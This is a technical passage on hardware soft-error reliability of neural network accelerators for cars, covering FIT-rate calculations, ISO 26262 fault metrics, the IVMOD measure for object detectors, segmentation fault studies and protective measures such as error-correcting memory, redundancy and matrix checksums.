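According to Rajaram, a chip maker following ISO 26262 should not use the AVF or error correction to reduce the base failure rate for soft errors. The base rate in the example therefore stays at 3,200 FIT, and any reduction for masking or protection has to come later in the analysis. By default, Texas Instruments assumes that half of transient faults in memory and digital logic are safe, and that no permanent faults are. With this default, the example has 1,600 FIT of dangerous faults before error correction and 16 FIT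 after it. The fault-injection result gave 0.64 FIT. If the limit is 10 FIT, the memory would pass only if the assessor accepts the measured SDC probability in place of the default.

### The calculation for Eyeriss

The 2017 study by Li and colleagues is an early and influential example of the full conversion. To turn their SDC probabilities for the Eyeriss buffers, given earlier, into FIT rates, they scaled the chip from its original 65-nanometre process to 16 nanometres, which enlarged its global buffer from 98 to 784 kilobytes. They took measurements from 28-nanometre memory, multiplied them by 0.65 to correct a mistake that the researchers who made the measurements had acknowledged privately, and extrapolated to a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit.

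For ConvNet, the small ten-class network, the global buffer gives

6.125 Mbit × 20.49 FIT per Mbit × 69.70% = 87.5 FIT

The same calculation gives the rates for the other buffers. The table lists them in FIT for 16-bit fixed-point numbers, with the sum in the last column.

| Network | Global buffer | Filter buffers | Image registers | Partial-sum registers | All buffers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
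| ConvNet | 87.47 | 62.74 | 3.57 | 2.82 | 156.6 |
| AlexNet | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.006 | 3.2 |
| CaffeNet | 0.09 | 2.71 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| NiN | 0.04 | 3.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that an unprotected accelerator can exceed the safety standard's limit by orders of magnitude. They take that limit to be 10 FIT for the whole system on chip (SoC), which contains the accelerator, processors and other circuits. Only ConvNet exceeds 10 FIT in these figures, by a factor of about 16, and its SDC probabilities were doubtful. In a separate test without ConvNet, they put the unprotected accelerator at 8.55 FIT with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 2.63 FIT with half precision. They argue more convincingly that the accelerator occupies only a small part of the SoC and should use only a small part of the 10 FIT, in which case even 3 FIT may be too much.

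The published figures are also inconsistent. The filter buffer rates match a design with 168 processing units, as in the original chip, but the paper lists 1,344 units for the scaled version, which would give AlexNet's filter buffers 24 FIT instead of 3. The lower figure is more plausible because, according to the 2025 retrospective by Li and colleagues, the scaling kept the chip's total area constant. The paper also makes each unit's filter buffer about ten times as large, so eight times as many units would hardly fit in that area.

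Faults can also strike the datapath, the registers inside the arithmetic units. These rates, again in FIT, depend strongly on the number format.

| Number format | ConvNet | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 32-bit fixed point, 21 integer bits | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
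| 32-bit fixed point, 5 integer bits | 1.73 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit fixed point, 5 integer bits | 0.84 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Failure rates differ between formats much as SDC probabilities did, but the buffers contribute far more failures than the datapath. NiN's filter buffers have nearly 1,000 times the failure rate of its datapath in the same 16-bit format, because they hold many more bits and the chip reads each value repeatedly.

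The datapath figures are lower limits because the model includes only the minimum registers needed to build the arithmetic units. The study also leaves out control logic, main memory, the host processor and the connections between them. Li and colleagues exclude control logic because, they argue, the host processor does most of the scheduling. Control logic could still add substantially to the failure rate, given how much global control contributed to NVDLA's.

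### How the definition of corruption changes the rate

Li and colleagues define four classes of silent corruption for image classifiers, each by comparison with a fault-free run:

- SDC-1: the top-ranked class is different.
- SDC-5: the new top-ranked class was not among the fault-free run's top five.
- SDC-10%: the confidence score of the top-ranked class changes by more than 10%.
- SDC-20%: that score changes by more than 20%.

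The choice of SDC type made little difference for the networks with 1,000 output classes. NiN produces no confidence scores, so only the two ranking-based SDC types apply to it. For ConvNet, SDC-5 was much rarer than SDC-1, while confidence changes were common.

The number of classes explains part of this. If an error changed the prediction to a random wrong class, that class would lie outside the original top five in 995 of 999 cases for a network with 1,000 classes, but in only five of nine cases for a network with ten. In practice, the new class is often one that already had a high score, which makes SDC-5 even rarer in a small network.

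The FIT rate is proportional to the SDC probability, so it depends on which SDC criterion is used. If the memory in the worked example has an SDC probability of 2% under SDC-1, 0.5% under SDC-5 and 5% under SDC-10%, its unprotected rate is 64, 16 or 160 FIT for the same chip and the same faults. Li and colleagues use SDC-1 for their main results because later software usually acts on the top-ranked class. This is sensible for a classifier, but it counts a lorry mistaken for a bird the same as a lorry mistaken for a bus. SDC-5 would exclude the second mistake only if "bus" ranked highly, and a class's rank has no fixed connection with how dangerous the mistake is.

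### The hardware metrics of ISO 26262

ISO 26262 doesn't use SDC probability. It asks whether random hardware faults could violate a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement such as "the steering must not move on its own". It then sorts faults by what stands between them and the violation:

- A single-point fault leads directly to a violation, and no safety mechanism covers the part.
- A residual fault occurs in a part that has a safety mechanism, but the mechanism doesn't catch it.
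- A latent fault does no harm alone and stays unnoticed, but allows a later fault to cause a violation.

*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO 26262* (Das and Taylor, 2016) illustrates this with electric power steering. The circuit that drives the steering motor has an estimated dangerous failure rate of 28 FIT. A check of the motor current detects 90% of these failures and opens a relay to cut the power. The other 10%, or 2.8 FIT, are residual faults. The 25.2 FIT that the check covers become dangerous only if the check or the relay has already failed. A relay stuck closed is a latent fault, because the driver notices nothing until the power has to be cut.

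The standard sets targets for three metrics. The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the failure rate that does not consist of single-point or residual faults:

SPFM = 1 − (single-point + residual failure rate) / total failure rate of safety-related hardware

The latent fault metric (LFM) looks at the failure rate that remains once those faults are set aside:

LFM = 1 − latent failure rate / (total failure rate − single-point and residual failure rate)

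The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is an absolute rate. The 2018 edition describes it, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018), as the average probability of failure per hour over the item's operational lifetime. For one part with one safety mechanism, a common approximation is

PMHF ≈ λ_residual + ½ × λ_covered × λ_latent × T

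Here λ_covered is the rate of faults that the mechanism catches, λ_latent is the rate at which the mechanism itself fails unnoticed, and T is the lifetime. The probability that the mechanism has already failed rises from zero to about λ_latent × T over the lifetime, so its average is about half that.

Das and Taylor use a lifetime of 9,500 operating hours. If we also assume a latent failure rate of 20 FIT for the relay, the second term is 0.0024 FIT, compared with 2.8 FIT from residual faults. A broken safety mechanism therefore adds very little to the PMHF, which helps explain why the standard has a separate metric for latent faults.

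Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU*, a support article on the company's automotive microcontrollers, lists the targets in the 2018 edition.

| Level | SPFM | LFM | PMHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 10⁻⁷ per hour (100 FIT) |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 10⁻⁷ per hour (100 FIT) |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10⁻⁸ per hour (10 FIT) |

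ASIL A has no PMHF target. Das and Taylor, who used the 2011 edition, describe the target as required for ASIL C and D and recommended for ASIL B. Infineon labels each set of target values as a "possible source" for deriving a target. The standard also allows engineers to evaluate each cause of a violation separately instead of calculating a PMHF.

Hardware can meet one target and miss another. Texas Instruments (2021) gives a raw failure rate of 19.31 FIT and a PMHF of 3.67 FIT for the TCAN1167-Q1, a chip for communication inside vehicles. The PMHF is well below 10 FIT, but the SPFM is 80.75%, which misses even the ASIL B target. Under the default assumption that half of all transient faults are safe, the memory example has an SPFM of 99.5%, which is high enough for ASIL D, but its residual faults total 16 FIT, which is above 10 FIT.

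### Whether 10 FIT applies to a chip or to the whole item

Papers on neural network hardware often treat 10 FIT as the limit for a chip. The 2025 retrospective by Li and colleagues repeats that ASIL D requires a soft-error rate below 10 FIT for the SoC. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, apply the limit to a self-driving car's chipset and give the small accelerator they study a share based on its area, between 0.12 and 0.27 FIT. *Risk assessment of muon single-event effects for low-altitude aircraft* (2026) uses the same limit for memory chips in these aircraft because they have no soft-error standard of their own.

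Sources closer to the standard describe a limit for the whole item, the complete system that carries out a function in the vehicle. Infineon refers to the risk that random hardware failures "of the item" violate a safety goal, and Das and Taylor place this violation at the top of their fault tree. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) applies 10⁻⁸ failures per hour to an entire vehicle guidance function. The chip maker NXP told a customer that it could not provide a PMHF for its chip because the value depends on the system's structure and use. NXP instead supplies residual and latent failure rates for customers to use in their own calculations.

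Texas Instruments publishes a PMHF for a single chip, but only under stated assumptions about its use. This figure is best understood as the chip's contribution to the PMHF of the whole item. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that if an electronic control unit accounts for 3 FIT, engineers can distribute the rest of the item's budget among its other hardware.

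On balance, this evidence indicates that 10 FIT limits how often random hardware faults in the whole item violate a safety goal. As a limit on one chip's silent corruptions, it is too generous because it must also cover faults in the camera, power supply, other computers and brake electronics, and permanent faults as well as soft errors. It is too strict in another respect, because a silent corruption may not violate any safety goal, for example if later frames remove the error.

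These errors don't reliably cancel out. If the chipset were allocated only 3 FIT of the item's budget, the allowance that He and colleagues calculated for NVDLA's flip-flops would fall from 0.2 to 0.06 FIT. But if only one silent corruption in 100 violated a safety goal, the 9.5 FIT they calculated for YOLO would fall to about 0.1 FIT. Determining which correction is larger requires analysing the rest of the car.

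### What the rate leaves out

A FIT rate measures how often failures occur, but not how severe they are. Failing to detect a child and slightly misplacing a parked car each count as one failure if the chosen definition of failure includes both. Measuring how badly faults degrade a detector's output requires other metrics.

The rate also doesn't depend on how long a fault lasts. A weight that stays wrong for an hour counts as one event in the formula, as does an activation that is wrong for one image. An engineer who instead multiplied the share of wrong images by the number of images per hour could count the same weight fault thousands of times.

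Independent faults coincide too rarely at these rates to matter much. The memory with 3,200 raw FIT has about a 0.001% chance of even one fault during a four-hour drive. But a single fault can corrupt many values at once, and an SDC probability measured with single-bit injections doesn't account for such faults.

Permanent faults need a separate raw rate, which manufacturers often take from reliability handbooks that differ in what they include. Rajaram notes that IEC TR 62380 counts failures of the solder joints between chip and circuit board, while the Siemens standard SN 29500 omits them and so gives more optimistic figures. ISO 26262 doesn't account for a failure rate that changes over time, so engineers approximate ageing with a constant, pessimistic rate over the product's lifetime.

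A failure rate per hour can mean per operating hour or per calendar hour. The IEC handbook's profile for an automotive motor controller assumes about 500 hours of operation out of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the same failures give a rate about 17 times lower per calendar hour than per operating hour.

For transient faults, the raw rate depends on the technology and the location. He and colleagues used a flip-flop rate equivalent to 75 FIT per megabit, nearly four times the rate that Li and colleagues used for both buffers and registers. Tyagi and colleagues calculated that silent corruption rates were on average 3.3 times lower for a 7-nanometre process than for a 16-nanometre one. They also found that ignoring disturbances in the logic between registers makes a chip look more reliable than it is, and the contribution from these disturbances tends to grow in newer processes. Texas Instruments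 bases its default rates on the neutron flux at sea level in New York, so a car in the mountains needs a higher figure.

These uncertainties can easily exceed the sampling error of a fault-injection campaign. The 3.90 FIT for NiN's filter buffers is estimated from about 124 silent corruptions in 3,000 injections, so its sampling error is below 20%. In the memory example, if the raw rate could be wrong by a factor of four either way and the SDC probability by a factor of two, the 0.64 FIT could be anything from 0.08 to about 5 FIT.

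## Measuring fault damage in object detection

Average precision (AP) is a standard accuracy score for object detectors. Qutub and colleagues show that measuring fault damage by how far AP falls after faults are injected can exaggerate the damage for one detector and hide it for another.

### How average precision works

Evaluators calculate AP from all the images in a test set together:

1. They sort the detections and the real objects by class.
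2. Within each class, they rank the detections by confidence, highest first.
3. They go down the ranking and match each detection to a real object that is still free, provided the boxes overlap enough. AP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5.
4. After each detection, they calculate precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far).
5. They plot precision against recall, replacing each precision value with the highest one at the same or greater recall. The area under the curve is the AP for that class.
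6. They average the results over all classes.

Suppose a test set contains ten pedestrians, and a detector finds eight of them with no false detections. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.8, so the AP is 0.8. If a fault then adds 100 ghosts (detections of objects that aren't there), all with lower confidence than the correct detections, they rank last and the AP stays at 0.8. But if the fault instead adds just eight ghosts with higher confidence than every correct detection, precision never rises above 8/16 and the AP drops to 0.4.

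The AP is also the same whether those eight ghosts appear in one image or in eight, although the difference matters a great deal for a car. Averaging over classes distorts the result too, because a class with five objects counts as much as one with 5,000. With eight classes, a fault that ruins the results for one rare class can lower the mean AP by up to 12.5 points.

Matching by confidence can also produce errors that a better pairing would avoid. Suppose two pedestrians stand close together. Box A has a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.6 with the first pedestrian and 0.55 with the second. Box B has a confidence of 0.8 and IoUs of 0.7 and 0.3 with the same pedestrians. Box A has the higher confidence, so it is matched before box B and paired with the first pedestrian, which leaves box B without a match. Pairing box A with the second pedestrian and box B with the first would have matched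 both boxes.

### Counting corrupted images with IVMOD

Qutub and colleagues designed IVMOD to avoid these problems by comparing each image with and without a fault. They define one rate for silent corruption and one for detectable errors:

IVMOD_SDC = (1/N) × Σ [(FP changes or FN changes) and no infinity or NaN occurs]

IVMOD_DUE = (1/N) × Σ [infinity or NaN occurs]

N is the number of inferences, each with a fault, and the expression in square brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives in the image. The formula doesn't need the number of true positives (TP), because every real object is either found or missed.

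To match boxes, the method assigns a penalty to every pair of a detection and a real object. Pairs with too little overlap or incompatible classes get the maximum penalty. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing items, then finds the matching with the lowest total penalty. Confidence does not affect the matching, so both pedestrians in the example above would be matched.

The following example has three images and one fault in each.

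| Image | Without the fault | With the fault | Invalid value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 found, 1 missed, 0 false | 4 found, 1 missed, 0 false | No | No corruption |
| 2 | 3 found, 1 missed, 1 false | 1 found, 3 missed, 41 false | No | SDC |
| 3 | 2 found, 0 missed, 0 false | 0 found, 2 missed, 0 false | NaN | DUE |

IVMOD_SDC and IVMOD_DUE are both 1/3, or 33%. The missed object in the first image doesn't count, because the detector misses it without the fault too. In the third image the detector loses everything, but the NaN makes the error detectable if the software checks for invalid values.

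### Results for three detectors

Qutub and colleagues tested YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on up to three image sets: COCO, which contains everyday photographs, and the driving sets KITTI and Lyft. They used 1,000 images from each set and injected 50,000 bit flips into 32-bit activations and another 50,000 into 32-bit weights. The flips were uniformly random, within the limits described earlier.

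Flips in activations silently corrupted 0.4% to 1.8% of images, and flips in weights corrupted 1.5% to 4.2%. With 50,000 injections, a rate of 0.4% has a 95% interval of about 0.35% to 0.46%. YOLOv3 also produced invalid values in about 0.9% of the runs with corrupted activations. In the other cases, the DUE rate was at most about 0.1%. Weight faults rarely produce invalid values because most trained weights are too close to zero for a single flip to give infinity or NaN.

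AP gave a very different ranking. For YOLOv3 on KITTI, weight faults reduced AP50 from 89.4% to 34.4%, although only about 3.2% of images were corrupted. The corrupted images averaged 59 extra false objects each, with confidence scores close to 1. In a test set of 1,000 images, 32 images would contain about 1,900 extra false objects, ranked ahead of nearly all the correct detections.

For Faster R-CNN on KITTI, activation faults changed AP50 by less than 0.1%. But they silently corrupted 0.7% of images, and those images lost a third of their correct detections on average. That is about 0.2% of the correct detections in the whole test set, which is too few to affect AP noticeably. The faults added hardly any false objects and left the confidence scores almost unchanged.

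The AP results also come from a test with a fault in every image. An AP50 of 34.4% would make a car useless, but no car would have a new fault in every frame. IVMOD_SDC is a probability given that a fault has occurred, so it can be used directly in the failure-rate formula. In the earlier example of a memory with 3,200 FIT of raw faults, an IVMOD_SDC of 3.2% gives about 102 FIT of silent corruptions before error correction.

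The 3.2% is also close to 1/32, the chance that a random bit flip hits the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number. Qutub and colleagues found that almost all the harmful weight faults were flips of this bit. YOLOv3's rate therefore reflects the number format as much as the network, and it could be quite different with 8-bit weights.

### How severe the corruption is

IVMOD treats one extra box and 300 extra boxes as the same event. Qutub and colleagues therefore recommend reporting it together with measures of severity. The first two are

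ΔFP = FP with fault − FP without fault

ΔFNₙ = (TP without fault − TP with fault) / TP without fault

In the second image of the example, the fault adds 40 false positives and the detector loses two of its three correct detections, so ΔFP is 40 and ΔFNₙ is 67%.

Planning software needs data on which space is free, so two further measures compare areas. The falsely filled area is the share of all pixels in the image that detections cover only in the run with the fault. The falsely emptied area is the share of pixels covered in the fault-free run that are no longer covered in the run with the fault. Overlapping boxes count once, so 100 ghost detections in the same place fill no more area than one.

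The table shows averages over the silently corrupted images. In each cell, the first figure is for activation faults and the second for weight faults.

| Detector and images | False objects added | Correct detections lost | Area falsely filled | Area falsely emptied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 333 / 198 | 42% / 23% | 37% / 40% | 4% / 15% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36 / 59 | 41% / 22% | 63% / 81% | 5% / 3% |
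| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 / 145 | 47% / 21% | 60% / 79% | 5% / 7% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 33 / 7 | 16% / 4% | 0.7% / 1.5% | 53% / 42% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0 / 0 | 25% / 10% | 1.7% / 0.3% | 41% / 78% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0 / 0 | 33% / 30% | 0% / 0% | 40% / 86% |

Faults make YOLOv3 detect objects that aren't there, while they make Faster R-CNN miss real ones. The number of false detections is a poor guide to how much of the image they cover. YOLOv3 produced far fewer on KITTI than on COCO, but they covered about twice as much of the image, because the faults made the average box on KITTI 8 to 15 times as large.

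The figures for emptied area are harder to interpret. YOLOv3 loses many correct detections but little occupied area, probably because the ghosts cover the same pixels. For Faster R-CNN on KITTI, weight faults removed 30% of correct detections but 86% of the occupied area. For both figures to hold, the lost boxes would have to be much larger than the others, and the average size of the remaining boxes would drop to roughly a fifth of the original average, but it fell only from 5,000 to 4,900 square pixels. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the share of detections lost is the safer measure for Faster R-CNN.

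Relaxing the class requirement hardly changes the results. A wrong class alone or a shifted box alone caused, on average, at most about three false positives per corrupted image in YOLOv3 and none in the other detectors. Most false objects either had both the wrong class and the wrong position or matched no real object.

### Permanent faults in a video

A ghost in a single frame may not affect the car, since tracking software can filter it out. A permanent fault is more dangerous if it produces a ghost in the same place in every frame. Qutub and colleagues tested this with YOLOv3 on a 126-frame Lyft video from a front camera. They injected 1,000 stuck-at-1 faults into activations and 1,000 into weights, one at a time. To save computing time, they injected faults only into exponent bits, then rescaled the results to all 32 bits.

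They counted an error at a pixel as persistent if it appeared in at least 10 of the last 15 frames. They assumed 30 frames per second, so 15 frames last half a second, which is their estimate of the critical reaction time. If a ghost moved, the tracker also searched within 50 pixels for the same ghost in earlier frames.

| Persistent ghosts | Activation faults | Weight faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
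| Any size | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| More than 15% of the image | 0.9% | 2.9% |

When the top exponent bit of a weight was stuck at 1, a persistent ghost appeared in 96% of cases and covered over 81% of the image on average. This is one of 32 bits, so it accounts for nearly all of the 3.0% of weight faults that caused a persistent ghost. Nearly every such fault therefore blocked a large part of the image. Persistent gaps where real objects had disappeared were much rarer, though in severe cases they amounted to more than 60% of the area of the correctly detected objects.

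The sampling error is about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, but all the results come from one video about four seconds long. They also apply only to bits stuck at 1. If bits are equally likely to be stuck at 0, and those faults are as harmless as Qutub and colleagues assume, the rates for all stuck bits would be half as high, at 0.9% and 1.5%.

The experiment shows that errors from permanent faults can get past a filter that removes brief errors. A real tracker uses more information than the 10-of-15 rule, such as an object's speed and shape. It might reject a ghost that covers most of the image, but it would still have to find the real objects behind the ghost.

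### Errors that IVMOD counts wrongly

If a fault makes the detector find a pedestrian it would have missed, IVMOD counts the change as corruption. Qutub and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the effect minor. Counting such corrections makes the SDC rate slightly pessimistic, and a weak detector has more errors that a fault could correct.

The opposite mistake happens when a fault changes which objects the detector finds but not how many. Suppose a scene contains three cars and a pedestrian, and the fault-free detector finds only the cars. With a fault, it finds the pedestrian and two of the cars. Both runs have one missed object and no false detections, so IVMOD records no corruption, although the missed car may be directly ahead. IVMOD also doesn't register a fault that lowers a box's IoU from 0.95 to 0.55, because both values count as a match.

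Ruospo and colleagues used a different rule for Tiny YOLO. They compared the faulty output directly with the fault-free output and called a fault unsafe if

- the number of detected objects changed
- the number stayed the same but the classes changed
- the position of the top-ranked object shifted by more than 5%

This rule would catch the swapped car and pedestrian, and it doesn't need hand-drawn boxes. But it would miss a swap between two cars if the top-ranked car stayed in place, and it doesn't count shifts in any other box. A team that stores the complete output of each run can apply both rules and inspect the cases where their results differ.

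The confidence threshold also affects IVMOD, even though matching doesn't depend on confidence. A lower threshold keeps more low-confidence detections, so a fault has more chances to change the count. RetinaNet's detections on COCO had an average confidence of only 0.11 in the fault-free runs. Many of them would probably never reach the planner of a real car, yet one more such box would count as corruption.

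Results can also vary greatly between images. Ruospo and colleagues tested only seven images, and one with several overlapping horses had by far the most unsafe faults. Faults in the first layer were about 10% more likely to be unsafe with this image, and in one example the network detected a single sheep instead of the horses. An average over many easy images can hide this sensitivity to crowded scenes.

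IVMOD also doesn't account for an object's distance or whether it matters to the car's path. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) criticises uniform fault sampling because most trials miss safety-critical moments. Its method selects bits partly by their effect on headway time, relative distance, acceleration and offset, and injects the faults in critical situations. Because it searches for the most harmful flips, it can reveal dangerous cases that random testing misses, but it doesn't estimate how likely a random fault is to cause one.

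### Newer detectors

*Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) applied IVMOD to two transformer-based detectors, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, and two convolutional detectors, YOLOv3 and SSD. The experiments ran about 3.3 million inferences on COCO, KITTI and the driving dataset BDD100K. Their main aim was to test a protective measure, but the results for the unprotected models can be compared with the earlier results.

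Syed and colleagues combine SDC and DUE into one rate, the share of inferences in which the detections change or an invalid value occurs. Without protection, they report rates of around 6%, which is higher than in the 2022 results, but they count only flips in the nine highest bits of each number, the sign and the exponent. If flips in the other 23 bits are harmless, the rate for a random flip across all 32 bits would be about 1.7%.

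On KITTI, weight faults lowered DINO-DETR's AP50 from 86.9% to 81.6%, a much smaller drop than YOLOv3's in 2022. In the layer-by-layer tests, vulnerability varied across a transformer's layers in a similar way on all three image sets. Syed and colleagues conclude that transformer detectors are inherently more resilient than convolutional ones. However, they injected faults into the linear layers of the transformers' attention blocks and into the convolutional layers of the other detectors. The comparison leaves out faults in the convolutional network that first processes DINO-DETR's input images. The results therefore suggest that attention layers are more resilient than convolutional layers, but do not establish this for complete detectors.

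Newer detectors can also fail under a few deliberately chosen bit flips, even when their average failure rate under random faults is low. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that flipping the sign of one selected weight reduced the box AP of Mask R-CNN to about 0.01. In YOLOv8-seg, one or two flips reduced detection performance by over 77%. In one image, the network stopped detecting a dog and reported a bird on its tail. By contrast, Ruospo and colleagues found no significant effect from random sign-bit faults in their campaign.

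### Segmentation and lane lines

A car can also use a segmentation network to locate the road. These networks assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel, so there are no boxes to count. The usual accuracy score is mean IoU (mIoU), which compares the predicted and correct pixels for each class and averages the results over the classes.

Like AP, mIoU can hide local damage. A pedestrian who occupies 4,000 pixels makes up only 0.2% of a two-million-pixel image. If a fault makes the model miss that pedestrian, the mIoU over a large test set with thousands of other pedestrians will barely change.

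*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) notes that few fault studies cover segmentation and that methods designed for classifiers don't transfer easily to it. The exceptions it lists include a study of DeepLabV3+ that separates critical from tolerable faults and one that applies statistical fault injection to U-Net. *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses a finer scale for DeepLabV3 on synthetic and real street scenes. Besides mIoU, it reports the shares of faults that are masked, have no impact, are tolerable or are critical. This scale separates minor changes along the edges of objects from serious errors, as the severity measures do for detectors.

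*Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception* (Munir, 2026), a master's thesis from Turin, compares three tasks in one network, YOLOP, which detects objects, marks the drivable area and finds lane lines in a single pass. Munir corrupted the network's weights in five spatial patterns: a single point, a row, a column, and two larger patterns called bullet wake and shattered glass. For each pattern, he ran 385 random scenarios on each of five driving videos and compared the output with that of the fault-free network.

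The table shows how often each task fell below a threshold of 0.9, averaged over the videos. For lane lines and drivable area, the threshold applies to the mean IoU between the faulty and fault-free outputs. For detection, it applies to the share of the original detections that remain.

| Pattern | Lane lines | Drivable area | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single point | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
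| Row | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Column | 0.6% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Bullet wake | 14.1% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Shattered glass | 14.0% | 4.3% | 3.2% |

Lane-line detection failed most often in every pattern, and the two extensive patterns were far more harmful than the others. The thesis also gives an overall failure rate for each pattern, but these rates are too low. A scenario should count as a failure if it misses any threshold, so overall failures can't be fewer than lane-line failures. Yet in the city video with the bullet-wake pattern, 73 scenarios missed the lane-line threshold and the thesis counts only 42 overall failures. The error also makes the thesis's ranking of shattered glass just ahead of bullet wake unreliable.

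Part of the difference between tasks comes from the IoU threshold. A sideways shift of one pixel lowers the IoU of a lane line ten pixels wide to 9/11, or 0.82, which fails the threshold, but leaves the IoU of a drivable area 600 pixels wide above 0.99. A fairer comparison would measure how many centimetres the lane and the edge of the road have moved on the ground.

The type of fault also makes detection look more robust. Munir mainly added random noise scaled to the normal spread of the weights in each layer. This noise can't turn a weight into 10³⁸, as flipping the top exponent bit can. Such enormous values caused most of the ghosts in YOLOv3, so the thesis provides little evidence that YOLOP's detector would withstand real bit flips.

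## Protective measures and the risk that remains

Designers can add measures that correct a fault, report it or make it harmless. For one component, the silent corruptions that still occur are

residual SDC rate = raw fault rate × SDC probability × (1 − coverage)

Coverage in this formula is the share of would-be silent corruptions that a measure prevents, which can differ greatly from the share of all faults it catches. A check that catches 99% of bit flips but misses the 1% that change the output has zero coverage. The combined coverage of two measures depends on how much the faults they miss overlap. If each has 90% coverage, 1% of the corruptions remain when the measures miss faults independently, but 10% remain when both miss the same ones.

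### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with each word of data, each recording whether a certain group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the chip reads the word, it recalculates the check bits, and the pattern of mismatches shows which bit flipped. An extra check bit covering the whole word distinguishes one flip from two. The usual code, SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), repairs one flip per word and reports two. Three flips look like one, so the chip may flip a correct bit and pass on a word with four wrong bits.

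The extra memory SECDED needs depends on the word length. It adds 8 check bits to a 64-bit word but 6 to a 16-bit word, which increases memory for the 16-bit word by 37.5%. In *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025) protected each 16-bit weight separately and set it to zero if the code detected two flips. This took 47.5% more chip area. They report that accuracy was over 300% higher than with SECDED alone when one bit in ten was wrong. That error rate is far higher than natural radiation causes, and they tested a small network for handwritten digits.

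The error-correcting code does not reliably correct larger memory faults. A broken driver circuit in a memory chip can corrupt up to 32 neighbouring bits, and the conventional scheme tested in *RangeGuard* (2026) corrected only 0.003% of such cases. Memory error correction also does not protect against faults in the arithmetic units and control logic.

### Duplicated and triplicated execution

Running the network twice and comparing the results also detects faults in the arithmetic. A disagreement doesn't show which copy is wrong, but adding a third copy allows a majority vote. Triplication more than triples the hardware because it also needs a voter. Designers can choose to triplicate only the most vulnerable layers, but they need one fault-injection campaign to find those layers and another to check the result.

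Duplicating execution on the same processor takes extra time. *FT-Transformer* (2025) reports an overhead of 62.5% for duplicated execution and 14.3% for limiting the range of values. In a separate comparison, checksums added 10.5%. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) cites an estimate that a self-driving car must process each image within 33 milliseconds. The detector YOLOv5 took 25.5 milliseconds, which leaves room for an overhead of about 30%. An overhead of 62.5% would increase its time to about 41 milliseconds.

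Running a network twice on the same processor and comparing the outputs catches a transient fault, but a stuck bit can produce the same wrong answer both times. Separate processors can also fail together because of common-cause faults, such as a dip in a shared power supply, overheating, a defect in their shared design, or a corrupted weight in memory that both copies of the network read. In the last case, both copies report the same wrong list of objects, so the comparison does not detect the fault.

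Engineers often estimate this risk with a beta factor, the share of one copy's failures that also affect the other. If two processors each have 64 FIT of silent corruption and the beta factor is 2%, common causes contribute 1.28 FIT. Independent transient faults would corrupt both processors within the same tenth of a second at a rate of less than a billionth of a FIT. Nearly all of the remaining risk therefore depends on how well the copies are separated. Designers can give them separate power supplies and memories, or delay one copy by a few clock cycles so that a disturbance hits the two at different steps of the calculation.

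Liu and colleagues describe a form of redundancy that uses fewer computing resources because several small networks vote instead of copies of one large network. The small networks have different weights, so they are less likely to make the same error, but their outputs can also differ when the hardware is working correctly.

### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a checksum can test a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose the activations A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

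The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums gives

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

These match the row sums of C, 19 + 22 and 43 + 50. Likewise, multiplying the column sums of A (4 and 6) by B gives 62 and 72, the column sums of C. If a fault turns the 22 into 30, the first row adds up to 49 instead of 41 and the second column to 80 instead of 72. The wrong entry is where that row and column meet, and subtracting the excess of 8 corrects it.

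Errors of +8 and −8 in the same row would leave the row sum unchanged, but they would change the column sums. A corrupted weight goes undetected if the chip calculates the checksum from that same weight. Designers can prevent this by storing the row sums of B in advance. If the 6 in B then becomes 14, the rows of the product add up to 49 and 117, while the stored sums still give 41 and 93.

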